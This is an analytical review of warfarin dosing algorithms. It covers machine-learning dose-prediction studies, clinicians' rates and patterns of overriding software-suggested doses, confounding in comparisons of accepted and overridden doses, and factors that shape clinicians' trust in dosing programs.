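The doses treated as correct were also doubtful. Choi and colleagues assumed that patients had reached the target INR of 2.0 to 3.0 by discharge, but the average last INR was 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the values were normally distributed, about 40% of patients left with an INR outside that range.

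The models' advantage disappeared when Choi and colleagues tested them on 891 patients from an American intensive-care database. The average error was 1.8 mg for the physicians and 1.8 to 2.0 mg for the models, and the physicians' doses were more often within 0.5 mg of the discharge dose. The models had been fitted to one hospital's patients, so they had little basis for predicting doses for the American patients, who weighed 24 kg more on average and more often had kidney disease (33%, compared with 10% in Seoul).

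In a further comparison, Choi and colleagues picked 20 cases in which the model was accurate and the original physician was not, and 20 in which the reverse was true. Five physicians predicted the discharge dose for these 40 cases and were right in 23%. The model was right in 50%, but the selection of cases had fixed that figure in advance, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is more accurate than physicians. The five physicians also agreed poorly with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their doses don't provide a single standard for a model to match.

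Predicting the next INR avoids much of this trouble, because a laboratory can later measure the actual value. *Development of a system to support warfarin dose decisions* describes a neural network that used four days of data to predict the INR on the fifth. It came within 0.3 of the measured value in 84.0% of 12,673 cases, and ten expert physicians did so in 81.9% of 2,000 predictions. When the program simulated repeated doses up to the eighth day, 53.4% of its predictions were within 0.3. Accurate predictions could help in choosing a dose, but the study did not compare the doses that the program and the physicians would have chosen.

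Costa, Gomez Doblas and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy*, point to a notable gap between how these models perform on their own hospital's data and how they perform elsewhere. Choi's results support this. But Costa and colleagues are wrong to say that nobody validated the INR-forecasting network externally. Its developers trained it on patients from one hospital and tested it on patients from two others, and *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a review published in September 2026, also describes the test data as external.

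### A curve for each patient

CURATE.AI, a system from Singapore, learns from one patient at a time, so it doesn't need a large collection of records. *AI‐assisted warfarin dose optimisation with CURATE.AI for clinical impact* (Gan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. The first fits a straight line to a patient's doses and day-to-day INR changes, which takes at least two different doses. The second fits a curve and needs three. The program then uses the line or curve to find the dose that should bring the INR to its target, and refits it after each new result.

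The paper illustrates the straight-line version with invented data, for which the fitted line is:

change in INR = 2.5 − daily dose in mg

According to this line, 2 mg raises the INR by 0.5 and 4 mg lowers it by 1.5, but in reality a higher dose of warfarin raises the INR. The example is only meant to show the arithmetic, but it also shows a weakness in the approach. Warfarin takes days to act, so today's change in INR mostly reflects earlier doses. Doctors also cut the dose when the INR is climbing, which can make low doses appear to cause high INRs. Two or three points are too few to separate the drug's effect from the doctor's reaction to the last test.

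Gan and colleagues tested both versions on the 2018 records of 127 patients, of whom 118 had enough data for the line and 92 for the curve. About 62% of the line's predictions and 61% of the curve's were within 20% of the measured INR. The team compared these figures with published results for other models in other patients. A comparison with a forecast that repeats the previous INR would have been more informative, since an INR seldom changes much in a day. The team also removed nine impossible or extreme predictions from each version, such as a negative INR. That is reasonable if a doctor will catch such errors, but it makes the program look more reliable than it would be without a doctor's review.

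No patient received a dose from CURATE.AI, so Gan and colleagues had to estimate what time in range would have been. They counted a prediction as a success if both the predicted and the measured INR were in range. They also counted it if both were too high, or both too low, provided that the patient's curve predicted that another dose between 0 and 14 mg would have reached the target. This second kind of success depends on the program's own prediction about a dose that the patient did not take.

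Even with this allowance, the estimated time in range did not differ significantly from the physicians' actual result. Gan and colleagues take this to suggest that the program performs about as well as physicians and could spare them some guesswork. The result does not support their further claim that the program may make dosing decisions more accurate than those of unaided clinicians.

### A prediction tool on a heart surgery ward

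St Michael's Hospital in Toronto has put a learned model into use. Dryden, Song and colleagues built the model, described in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* (2023), for patients who start warfarin after heart surgery and are unusually sensitive to the drug in the first days. It uses a patient's first three doses and INRs, along with age, sex, type of operation, illnesses and other medicines, to predict the dose that will bring the INR into range by discharge.

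Dryden and colleagues trained the model only on patients who had gone home with an INR in range, so the doses it learned from had worked at least at discharge. The best version for most patients was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In 195 heart surgery patients, its average error was 1.13 mg a day, and 39.5% of its predictions were within 20% of the actual dose. It was only slightly more accurate than a form of linear regression, which had an average error of 1.22 mg. An error of 1.13 mg is fairly large, given that the median discharge dose was only 3 mg.

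The hospital launched the tool as a web calculator in September 2021. By May 2022 only 18 eligible patients had gone home on warfarin, because the pandemic had reduced the number of operations. Dryden and colleagues report that 11 of the 18 (61.1%) left with an INR in range, compared with 305 of 641 patients (47.5%) between 2011 and 2019. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.37).

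The 11 includes only patients who were in range on the dose the tool predicted, while the earlier figure includes everyone in range on any dose. Two more patients were in range on lower doses than predicted, so the comparable count is 13 of 18, or 72%, and the same statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is more encouraging than the published result, but 18 patients are still far too few. The true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 90%, and other aspects of care may have changed since 2019.

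Fourteen of the 18 patients went home on a dose in line with the tool's prediction. Three of these 14 had INRs below the target range, at 1.65, 1.90 and 1.93. The other four patients went home on different doses, and two of them had INRs in range.

Unity Health Toronto's *Prescribing warfarin for heart surgery patients is complex*, an article from the network that runs the hospital, presents the tool as a reference for clinicians, who still choose the dose. Dryden, a pharmacist, says it gives clinicians more confidence when they are struggling to find the right dose for a patient. Song calls it "almost like a second opinion" and reports positive feedback. Both led the project, and the article quotes no other user. Their comments explain how they want staff to use the tool but are weak evidence of how much staff rely on it.

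### AI-WAR and its large gain

The most striking result for a system with a learned model comes from two hospitals in Hunan, China. In *AI-WAR*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people on long-term warfarin, most of them after heart valve surgery. Half used the AI-WAR software and half had ordinary care. The software reminded patients to have their INR tested, alerted their physicians and suggested a dose, which the physicians considered when deciding on treatment.

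Median time in range was 81.3% with AI-WAR and 48.7% without it, a gap of almost 33 points, compared with a gain of 1.2 points in Poller's large trial. A better dose calculation is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the design of the AI-WAR study suggests several other explanations.

Patients chose their own group, and those who opted to learn new software and report their results may already have been more careful about taking their tablets and getting tested. Li and colleagues tried to make the groups comparable by matching 118 patients from each on age, sex, body size, illnesses and reason for treatment, but they could not match on motivation because they had no measure of it.

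The groups also received different care. The AI-WAR patients had genetic testing and organised follow-up by physicians who could see all their results. Patients in the other group found their own hospitals and doctors, and the investigators telephoned them every two weeks but did not intervene. Li and colleagues accept that the gain reflects the whole service and suggest that more frequent monitoring may have contributed. But the matched groups had almost the same number of INR tests (1,210 and 1,223), so any benefit from the follow-up probably came from what physicians and patients did with the results.

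The target ranges may have favoured the software too. The study's target INR after a mechanical valve replacement was 2.0 to 2.5, while national guidance in China gives 1.5 to 2.5. A doctor outside the study who followed that guidance would have considered an INR of 1.8 on target, although it was below the study's range. About 47% of the comparison group's tests were below range, compared with 26% in the AI-WAR group, which accounts for most of the difference between the groups.

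Fülöp and colleagues describe a study of an internet clinic with machine-learning guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its patients spent 80.6% of the time in range, compared with 79.9% for patients at ordinary hospital clinics. The internet clinic did about as well as AI-WAR, but its advantage was much smaller because the clinics it was compared with controlled warfarin much better than AI-WAR's comparison group did.

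The published adverse event rates in AI-WAR contain an error. Li and colleagues report 18 events in the AI-WAR group and 37 in the comparison group, and give these as 9.6% and 19.7%. Each group had 118 patients, so the correct figures are 15.3% and 31.4%. The published percentages would be correct for groups of 188. Events were about half as common with AI-WAR either way, but a simple comparison of the counts gives a p-value of about 0.003, whereas the published value is less than 0.001.

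The patients' software contained an older, one-directional model, although the paper's title credits a bidirectional LSTM with the improvement. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a patient's visits in order and carries information forward from one to the next, and a bidirectional one also reads them backwards. Li and colleagues ran the bidirectional model on the records afterwards, and nobody received a dose based on it.

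The older model's doses were within 20% of the prescribed dose in 66.6% of 1,741 decisions, and when it erred, its dose was usually too high. If physicians saw these doses on screen, they prescribed a dose that differed by more than 20% in about a third of cases. This is another reason to doubt that the dose calculations produced the gain.

The new model's dose was within 20% of the prescribed dose in 80.3% of cases, and in 93.2% once the dose was stable. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Li and colleagues defined a stable dose as one that had not changed for 14 days, and the model is given the patient's previous dose. A rule that repeated that dose would be right nearly every time. Accuracy was lowest at the first two visits, at 67.5% and 65.3%, when clinicians have the least information and most need help.

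### Accuracy figures and patient safety

The October 2025 review by Fülöp and colleagues is the most complete survey of this work, covering 14 studies from 2022 to 2025 with 122,411 patients. Eleven of the studies were retrospective, so the model usually had no influence on treatment. Seven included some form of external validation, but most of these used later patients from the same institution. Six of the studies came from China, and none came from Africa or South America.

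Fülöp and colleagues judged only three of the 14 studies to be at low risk of bias, and those three reported smaller gains than the four at high risk. No study reported a negative result, so the reviewers suspect that some negative results went unpublished.

The model with the best fit in the review comes from *A Prediction Model of Stable Warfarin Doses in Patients* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It accounted for 98% of the variation in dose among people with new mechanical valves. That figure is suspiciously high, since genes and clinical facts together explained little more than half of the variation in Gage's 2008 formula. The study's 413 patients all came from one Beijing hospital and had already reached a stable dose, and Guo and colleagues split them at random into training and testing groups. Fülöp and colleagues think the model probably fitted chance features of a small data set.

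The review is less reliable on Petch's study. It wrongly describes the model as a support vector machine. The study's 56% measures how closely centres' consistency tracks their time in range, but the review treats it as a measure of how well the model predicts doses. It then contrasts the 56% with Guo's 98% as evidence that such models fail in mixed populations, although the two figures aren't comparable.

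Fülöp and colleagues also calculate, from Petch's hazard ratio, that 91 patients would need treatment for a year to prevent one stroke, embolism or major bleed. The ratio cannot support this figure because it compares centres by how closely their past doses matched the model's advice, rather than comparing patients treated with and without the model.

The review's main complaint is justified. Only three of the 14 studies reported any bleeding, clots or deaths, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding. Fülöp and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 3,500 patients per group to show a fall in the yearly bleeding rate from 2% to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the standard formula gives about 10,800 per group, or 21,600 in total, which is more than Poller's trial had in both groups together.

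## When clinicians change the suggested dose, and with what result

Few machine-learning models have dosed patients in routine care, so most of the evidence on how clinicians treat a suggested dose comes from older programs. In the two largest sets of records, from New Zealand and Sweden, clinicians changed a little under a quarter of the suggested doses. Patients' next INRs were somewhat worse after an override, and both research teams concluded that following the software was usually better. However, clinicians may override mainly in the patients who are hardest to dose, which makes that conclusion less certain.

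### How often clinicians override

Harper and colleagues audited three years of INR Online records for about 3,660 patients at 60 general practices and pharmacies in New Zealand. Users overrode the program at 17,416 of 74,330 tests, or 23.4% (the abstract gives 23.3%). In nearly half of these, they changed the dose by 0.5 mg a day or less. For a patient on 5 mg a day, 0.5 mg is 10% of the dose, as large as most steps in the threshold rules, though Harper and colleagues call such changes small.

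The Swedish registry AuriculA holds about ten times as many suggestions. According to *Anticoagulation treatment in patients with a mechanical heart valve*, a thesis from Umeå University, staff changed 178,994 of 769,933 suggested doses, or 23.2%. The two rates are similar but not directly comparable, because AuriculA's program, unlike INR Online, makes no suggestion for some patients. If its criteria exclude difficult patients, Swedish staff changed doses about as often in an easier group.

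A small English audit found a higher rate. In *Lessons from the implementation of a near patient anticoagulant monitoring service*, de Lusignan, Singleton and Wells (2004) studied practice nurses who dosed warfarin with a program called Eider. Their trainers had told them to change the suggested dose only for a good reason. Eleven nurses each recorded 15 patient visits, and they changed the dose at 67 of the 165 visits (41%), lowering it at 56 and raising it at 11. The count of 11 comes from the paper's chart. The text gives nine, and the discussion puts the overall rate at 35%, but only the chart's numbers add up to 165. The nurses also changed the date of the next visit in 45% of cases. They may not be typical, since they recorded the visits soon after a workshop at which they had expressed anger at the software.

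*Warfarin Dosing Algorithms and the Need for Human Intervention* (Kasner, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that 16% of the 1,015 participants in the COAG trial of starting-dose formulas had at least one exception to the prescribed dose within four weeks. This is a share of patients, not of doses. If each patient had six dosing decisions and clinicians overrode 3% of doses at random, about 17% of patients would have at least one override. At INR Online's override rate of 23.4%, about 80% would. The paper fairly describes human intervention as frequent when counted by patient, but clinicians probably changed only a small share of doses.

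Overriding the dose also took more effort in COAG. Clinicians did not know the dose, so they could not object to it simply because it looked wrong. If they had a concern that the protocol might not cover, they had to contact a medical monitor, who knew the dose and could approve an exception.

About 90% of the exceptions came after day five. By then both groups followed the same adjustment rule, which helps explain why exceptions were about as common with the genetic formula (15% of patients) as with the clinical one (17%). Heart failure was the only characteristic at the start of treatment that predicted an exception, and it roughly doubled the odds (odds ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.02). Heart failure can make patients more sensitive to warfarin, and neither the Consortium's formula nor Gage's clinical one includes it.

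Doctors rarely overrode the suggested dose in a study of children who had had heart surgery at Glenfield Hospital in Leicester. *Personalised Warfarin Dosing in Children Post-cardiac Surgery* (Al-Metwali, Rivers and colleagues, 2019) tested a mathematical model of how warfarin acts in the body, and doctors reviewed each dose it suggested before prescribing it. They overrode 4 of 212 doses (1.9%) in five children who were new to warfarin, and 22 of 571 (3.9%) in 26 children already taking it. The doctors may have been more willing to follow the model because the purpose of the study was to test it.

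Staff at the University of Wisconsin even more closely followed a dosing program for heparin, an injected anticoagulant that acts within minutes. *Evaluation of an adaptive, rule-based dosing algorithm to maintain therapeutic anticoagulation* (Kalscheur, Martini and colleagues, 2023) covers 139 ablations for atrial fibrillation, in which a doctor treats the heart rhythm by destroying small areas of heart tissue through a catheter. Staff followed 98.8% of the program's suggestions for single injections and 96.2% of those for the continuous infusion.

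That rate is weak evidence about warfarin dosing. Nurses measured clotting every 10 to 15 minutes at first, so they soon saw whether a dose had worked, while a warfarin clinic may wait two weeks to find out. The hospital had also spent months adjusting the program to its own patients before the evaluation began. Nurses still used their judgement on the blood tests, repeating any that seemed inaccurate before relying on the result. The paper also lists the company behind the program among its authors' affiliations.

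### Who overrides, and in which direction

Doctors using INR Online changed the suggested dose at 28.2% of tests, and pharmacists did so at 21.1%. The two groups made changes of up to 0.5 mg a day about equally often (10.8% of tests for doctors and 11.1% for pharmacists). The difference came from larger changes, which doctors made at 17.4% of tests and pharmacists at 10.0%.

The pharmacists' lower rate may not mean they trusted the program more. They had never managed warfarin before, had taken a one-day course, and worked under a strict protocol that recommended following the program closely. The doctors were experienced and had no such protocol.

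Both groups intervened most when the INR was low. At an INR of 1.5, users changed up to half of the suggested doses, compared with fewer than 20% when the INR was in range. When the INR was below the range, they tended to give less warfarin than the program suggested, and the doctors made the larger reductions. Harper and colleagues suspect that doctors worry about bleeding.

The English nurses were cautious too. They gave less than the suggested dose about five times as often as they gave more, and three-quarters of their reductions were by about 0.5 mg a day. They attributed the lower doses to intuition and caution. They generally gave more only when a patient's INR was hard to control and had fallen well below the target range.

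This caution may prevent some bleeding, but at an INR of 1.5 it leaves the patient under-treated for longer.

### What happened to the next INR

Harper and colleagues checked how close each patient's next INR came to the target. If the INR was below the target and the user changed the suggested dose, the next INR was significantly lower than when the user had accepted it. The gap was wider when the starting INR was lower, and wider for doctors than for pharmacists. If the INR was above the target, overriding the suggested dose made little difference.

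The doctors' patients also had poorer control overall. They were in range 67.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the pharmacists' patients, and below range 21.1% of the time, compared with 15.1%. Harper and colleagues, two of whom are directors of the company that makes INR Online, conclude that clinicians could achieve better control by following the program more closely.

The doctors' extra overrides are too few to account for the 7.7-point gap in time in range. They affected about 7% of tests, so even if each one turned a period spent entirely in range into one spent entirely out of range, time in range would fall by only about 7 points. The doctors' larger dose changes may have added to the gap, but differences between the two groups of patients probably explain much of it.

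In AuriculA, the next INR was between 2.0 and 3.0 after 72% of accepted suggestions and 67% of changed ones. The average distance from an INR of 2.5 was 0.44 after an accepted dose and 0.48 after a changed one. A difference of 0.04 would be too small to matter for a single patient, since two tests on the same day can differ by much more.

*Computer aided warfarin dosing in the Swedish national quality registry AuriculA* also compares accepted and changed doses separately for each of the program's seven possible suggestions. For patients with three previous INRs on record, accepted doses did better than changed ones for six of the suggestions and equally well for the other. The registry's investigators found that manual dosing did better in some cases, and they planned to improve the algorithm there.

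### The problem of harder cases

Accepted and overridden doses can have different results even if clinicians and software are equally good at choosing doses. Suppose a clinic has 100 stable patients and 100 unstable ones. Whoever chooses the dose, the stable patients reach the therapeutic range 70% of the time and the unstable patients 45% of the time. Suppose also that clinicians override the software for 10% of the stable patients and 50% of the unstable ones.

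| | Suggested dose accepted | Suggested dose overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Stable patients | 90, of whom 63 reach the range | 10, of whom 7 reach the range |
| Unstable patients | 50, of whom 22.5 reach the range | 50, of whom 22.5 reach the range |
| All patients | 85.5 of 140, or 61% | 29.5 of 60, or 49% |

Patients appear to do 12 points better when clinicians accept the suggested dose than when they override it, although the choice of dose made no difference to any patient. The gap appears because most of the accepted doses were for stable patients and most of the overridden ones were for unstable patients.

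Overrides can look harmful even when they help patients. If each override in this clinic raised the patient's chance of reaching the range by 5 points, overridden doses would succeed 54% of the time, compared with 61% for accepted doses.

A mild preference for overriding in difficult cases is enough to produce the gap seen in AuriculA. If the clinicians in the example overrode 16% of the stable patients' doses and 30% of the unstable patients', their overall override rate would be 23% and accepted doses would appear to do 5 points better, which matches both Swedish figures. Harder cases could therefore explain all of the Swedish result, although this does not prove that they do.

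### How the studies dealt with it

Comparing doses within each of AuriculA's seven suggestions is fairer than comparing them across all patients, because two patients for whom the program suggests a 10% rise probably have similar recent INRs. But staff still chose which of the two to override, and may have known that one of them had just started an antibiotic.

Harper and colleagues accept that the doctors probably had more complex patients, but argue that this cannot explain the low INRs after an override. They reason that an unstable patient's INR swings both above and below the target, so the average INR should stay close to the target as long as the program's doses are right.

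This argument fails for patients whose INR is low for a lasting reason. If a patient has an INR of 1.5 because they keep forgetting tablets, a doctor who knows this has good reason to raise the dose by less than the program suggests. If the patient goes on forgetting them, the next INR will also be low, and that result will be counted against the override in the audit. The doctors' patients seem to have been less reliable than the pharmacists' patients. They were more than a week late for 14.0% of their tests, compared with 5.6% for the pharmacists' patients.

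The audit's evidence that the program doses accurately has a similar weakness. It comes only from tests at which users accepted the suggestion, so it leaves out every case in which a clinician thought the suggestion was wrong. Nobody knows what the next INR would have been if those patients had taken the suggested dose.

Hospital admissions recorded in INR Online are a direct sign that clinicians overrode the suggested dose in harder cases. Among the doctors' patients, the patient had been admitted since the last test in 0.6% of cases where the doctor accepted the suggestion, 1.9% where the doctor gave less and 1.8% where the doctor gave more. For the pharmacists' patients, the figures were 1.6%, 3.2% and 3.3%. Admissions were two to three times as common before an override, but they were still too rare to explain much of the difference in INRs. They suggest that these patients were also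 more often ill in ways that nobody recorded.

The audit is stronger evidence against cautious doses at low INRs than against overriding in general. Users gave smaller doses than the program suggested in the same situations where the next INR came out too low, and a smaller dose of warfarin leads to a lower INR. Harder cases may explain some of this effect but are unlikely to explain all of it.

Slightly worse INRs do not necessarily lead to more strokes or bleeds. Another AuriculA study, of 40,449 patients with atrial fibrillation, linked good INR control to fewer complications. In TCTMD's *Good Warfarin Management Prevents Complications in A-fib Patients, Swedish Study Contends*, John Alexander and Laine Thomas of Duke University pointed out that patients with good control are generally at lower risk to begin with, so the link is unlikely to be entirely causal.

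The study of children at Glenfield Hospital used random assignment to compare dosing methods, not to test overrides. The 26 children already on warfarin spent six months on the model's doses and six months on doctors' usual dosing, in random order. Time in range was 85.5% with the model and 80.2% with usual dosing, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

When Al-Metwali and colleagues left out five children whose treatment had been interrupted by illness or surgery, the gap grew to 8.5 points and became significant (p = 0.03). Four of the five interruptions had happened during the model's six months, so leaving these children out favoured the model. Both results are for the model's doses after a doctor's review, so they cannot show whether the 22 overrides helped or harmed.

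### When an override is justified

Clinicians have good reason to override the suggested dose when they have important information about the patient that the program lacks. A University of Washington checklist (2020) gives the changes that staff should ask about when they assess a patient on warfarin. With any of these changes, a dose based on the INR alone can be wrong.

| What the clinician learns | Why the suggested dose may be wrong |
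|---|---|
| The patient has started or stopped another medicine | The INR may not yet reflect the change |
| The patient has missed tablets or taken the wrong dose | The INR reflects a different dose from the one on record |
| The patient is acutely ill, or another condition has changed | The patient's response to warfarin may have changed, perhaps only for a time |
| The patient is eating more or less vitamin K, or drinking more or less alcohol | The dose that used to suit the patient may no longer do so |
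| The patient has been in hospital or has had an invasive procedure | Staff may have stopped warfarin or changed other medicines |
| The planned course of treatment is over | The patient may not need another dose |

The clearest case for changing the suggested dose is when a patient starts another medicine, because the dose may need to change before the INR does. UW Health's *Warfarin Management* (2021), a protocol for inpatients, advises cutting the warfarin dose by 30% for patients who start fluconazole, an antifungal, or metronidazole, an antibiotic. For the combined antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, it advises making the cut before the first tablet, to avoid a dangerously high INR.

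A low INR is harder to judge. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *How to identify causes of a subtherapeutic INR* stresses that staff need to find the cause because it affects treatment. For example, forgotten tablets and a new long-term medicine call for different doses.

Clinicians also need to know what the program has already taken into account. Some programs, such as INR Online, collect information about new medicines, so a clinician might lower the dose because of an antibiotic when the program has already done so.

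General unease is a weaker reason to change the dose, especially when the INR is already low. An earlier blood test is often a better precaution, because it can show whether the dose is too high or too low. The English nurses sometimes arranged one, for example when an elderly patient might be confused about the tablets.

### What a randomised test would look like

To find out whether overriding does harm, researchers would have to randomise at the moment a clinician wants to override. The clinician would enter a preferred dose and the reason for it. If the reason was clearly safety, such as bleeding, an operation or a new interacting medicine, the patient would get the clinician's dose and stay out of the comparison. Otherwise a computer would choose at random between the clinician's dose and the program's, and the researchers would compare the patients' next INRs and time in range.

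Both groups would then contain the same mix of easy and hard cases, apart from chance differences. In the invented clinic, the 60 patients whose doses the clinicians wanted to change would form two groups of 30, each with about 5 stable and 25 unstable patients. Both groups would reach the range about 49% of the time, and the researchers would correctly conclude that overriding made no difference.

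Such a trial would be practical. By the standard sample-size formula, it would need about 1,330 overrides in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as AuriculA's (72% against 67%). It would need more if the same patients appeared repeatedly, because their results would not be independent. INR Online's users made about 5,800 overrides a year during the audit, so a program of that size could supply enough cases within a year or two, even if clinicians excluded many for safety. Detecting a difference in strokes or major bleeds would require far more patients.

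## What makes clinicians trust a dosing algorithm

In New Zealand and Sweden, clinicians accepted about 77% of the doses their software suggested. Such acceptance may take time to develop. In Poller's 1998 trial, five European centres used dosing software for the first time. According to *Computers beat out staff* (1999), a news report for health professionals, staff made many of the decisions themselves for the first few weeks because they mistrusted the program. After that they stopped intervening and used only its doses.

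The abstract of Poller's paper does not mention mistrust or interventions. The news report gives no figures for either and does not explain why staff stopped intervening. They may have been impressed by their patients' INRs, or they may have stopped for reasons unrelated to how well the program worked, such as growing used to it or getting tired of checking it.

Staff could not have learned in a few weeks that the program dosed better than they did. It dosed 137 patients, about 27 per centre. With a test every two weeks, a centre would have seen about 55 results in the first month. The program eventually led by 10 percentage points in time in range, but a centre would have needed about 370 results from each method for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 55 results, staff could have noticed if the program was often badly wrong, but they could easily have missed occasional errors.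 If one suggestion in 100 were dangerous, a centre would have had a 58% chance of seeing none in that month.

### A measurable target and quick feedback

Maintenance dosing is a narrow task with an agreed measure of success. The nurse and the program aim for the same INR range, and a blood test shows whether the patient has reached it. This should make a program easier to judge, but only if staff understand the measure.

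*Qualitative Evaluation of a Clinical Decision-Support Tool for Improving Anticoagulation Control* (Dalmau Llorca, Castro Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups held in 2019 and 2020 with 20 nurses and 13 family doctors in Catalonia. After each INR test, the tool calculated the patient's time in therapeutic range (TTR) over six months and, if this was below 65%, advised staff to consider a direct oral anticoagulant. It did not suggest doses. Some participants did not know the tool existed, others were unsure what the TTR figure meant, and some preferred to judge INR control by hand.

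The tool and the manual method could also give different results. Staff previously counted the share of tests in range and treated 60% as adequate, so a patient with five of eight tests in range (62.5%) would pass. The tool counts days instead of tests, so it might give the same patient 55% and issue an alert. A nurse who doesn't know why the results differ could easily conclude that the tool is unreliable.

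A nurse who accepts an algorithm's suggestion usually sees the patient's next INR within weeks, but she never finds out what her own choice of dose would have done. She also sees too few strokes and bleeds to learn from them. At the event rate in Poller's 2008 trial, a nurse with 100 patients would see about six bleeds or clots a year, whichever dosing method she used.

### Trust after visible errors

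Even with good dosing, patients' INRs are out of range about a third of the time, so staff often see the software miss its target. Experiments suggest that seeing these misses should lower their trust in it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether to be paid according to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake. In one of the two kinds of forecasting tested, the humans' error was nearly twice the algorithm's, according to a passage quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a review of forensic methods.

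In the 1998 trial, by contrast, staff relied on the program more as they gained experience with it. This may be because an abnormal INR is not clearly caused by the program. A nurse who sees an INR of 3.4 can blame an antibiotic or a change in diet, whereas a wrong forecast is clearly the algorithm's error. Another possible reason is that staff dosed the other half of the patients themselves and could see how often those INRs were out of range. This explanation is weaker, because people in Dietvorst's experiments avoided the algorithm even after seeing such a comparison.

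It is also debatable whether the early mistrust was algorithm aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some researchers use the term only when people can recognise that the algorithm is better, while others use it for any disapproval of an algorithm that may be better. Under the narrower definition, the staff were not averse. They had no evidence yet that the new program would choose doses better than they did, so their caution was reasonable.

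*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) cites some studies in which people preferred an algorithm's advice, some in which they preferred a human's, and some that found no difference. It also cites evidence that people form attitudes to algorithms early, apparently regardless of how well a particular one performs. If so, some of the mistrust in 1998 may have been about computers in general and faded as people got used to them.

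### The right to override

The staff in the 1998 trial could change the program's dose, while people in the first set of experiments had to choose one forecaster or the other. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested the effect of letting people change an algorithm's output. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and their results improved. This held even when they could make only very limited changes.

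This may help explain why nearly half of the overrides that Harper and colleagues recorded in the INR Online audit changed the dose by 0.5 mg a day or less. People who mainly want some say in the result might make many changes this small. But the researchers did not ask users for their reasons, and some users may only have been rounding the dose to suit the patient's tablets.

The warfarin studies cannot show how much being allowed to override the algorithm contributes to trust, because staff were allowed to do so in all of them. The Catalan tool offers a rough comparison. In its pilot version, an alert stopped the nurse from continuing the visit until she had interrupted a doctor, and both nurses and doctors objected. The developers then added an "Accept" button that let the nurse acknowledge the alert and continue, but some participants complained that it encouraged them to ignore the warning.

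### Small steps and rules that staff can check

A clinician who doubts a 10% dose change can try it and correct it after the next test, so small steps should be easier to accept than large ones. In the New Zealand audit, users overrode fewer suggestions when the INR was in range, where the program usually has little to correct, than when it was low. This fits the idea, but fear of bleeding would produce the same pattern. Small steps also make it less risky to override a suggested dose, and correcting the next dose cannot undo a stroke or a bleed in the skull.

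Visible rules are another possible source of trust. Marcolino, Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System for Monitoring*, describe a Brazilian program with 210 written messages, 70 of them about the warfarin dose. One applies to patients with a target range of 2 to 3 and an INR between 1.51 and 1.79. It suggests considering a 10% increase in the weekly dose if:

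- at least one INR in the previous 84 days was out of range
- the patient has taken the tablets as prescribed
- the patient has not been eating more leafy greens or drinking tea

The message also includes a question about whether staff had trouble drawing the blood, which could have affected the result. A pharmacist can check each of these points before accepting the suggestion.

The rules also made the program easier to test. A team entered invented patients for whom they already knew the right advice and checked whether the program gave it. Most of the faults were spelling mistakes and misplaced brackets and logical connectors. A misplaced bracket can make a rule apply to the wrong patients, and a user might never notice because the message would look normal.

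It is less clear that visible rules made users trust the program. Marcolino and colleagues interviewed seven pharmacists who had used it, and in the published quotations they praise its clear layout and its graphs of INR and TTR but do not discuss the logic behind its doses. INR Online's users accepted most of its suggestions without access to its formulas. However, Dalmau Llorca and colleagues cite research on other heart-rhythm software in which senior family doctors demanded full transparency and the freedom to challenge the software's advice. Visible rules may therefore matter to some clinicians, but many will follow a program without them.

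### Long use and published trials

Clinics came to depend on dosing software before researchers had shown that it was safe. *A multicentre randomised clinical endpoint study of PARMA 5* reports that use had grown although nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of any individual program. DAWN AC was already one of the most widely used programs when *A multicentre randomised assessment of the DAWN AC computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage* appeared. Poller and colleagues attribute the software's spread to rising demand for anticoagulants, which was overwhelming clinics. Large trials may have reassured later users, but they cannot explain why the first clinics adopted the programs.

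Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that it is sensible to trust a spreadsheet that has worked for years not to make an unprecedented error. This argument supports trust in a warfarin dosing program most strongly in common situations, such as a stable patient whose INR is slightly low, because staff have seen the program handle many of them. It is weaker for rare situations and may fail after an update. For example, PARMA 5 was a new version when Poller and colleagues tested it, so experience with earlier versions could not show that its changes were safe.

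Trust can also come from reputation. Chattopadhyay (2018) designed 11 types of drug-interaction alert for physicians, with cues such as an endorsement from a department head, a record of previous actions or advice from colleagues. Physicians were less likely to override alerts with any of these three cues than the standard alert. An endorsement is useful if the expert has tested the system. Otherwise, it can make physicians follow an alert more often even though the alert is no more accurate.

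### Training, protocols and workload

Nurses and pharmacists often dose warfarin under a protocol, so the program's suggestion is the default. New Zealand's pharmacists, who worked this way and were new to managing warfarin, overrode fewer doses than experienced doctors. The pharmacists in *The quality of pharmacist-led community warfarin management across 2 provinces in Canada* also had delegated authority to change doses. They completed a certificate course in anticoagulation and could override INR Online's suggested doses.

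Training seems to have mattered in Brazil, where most of the pharmacists had not routinely monitored patients on warfarin before. They took an online course on anticoagulation and then had individual training on the program. One said that without the theory the software "wouldn't be of much advantage for me". In Catalonia, the official introduction to the tool was two information notes, though some managers and colleagues gave further help. This limited introduction may be one reason several users did not understand the tool. The Catalan nurses also had no authority to change a patient's anticoagulant, so they had to pass each alert to a doctor.

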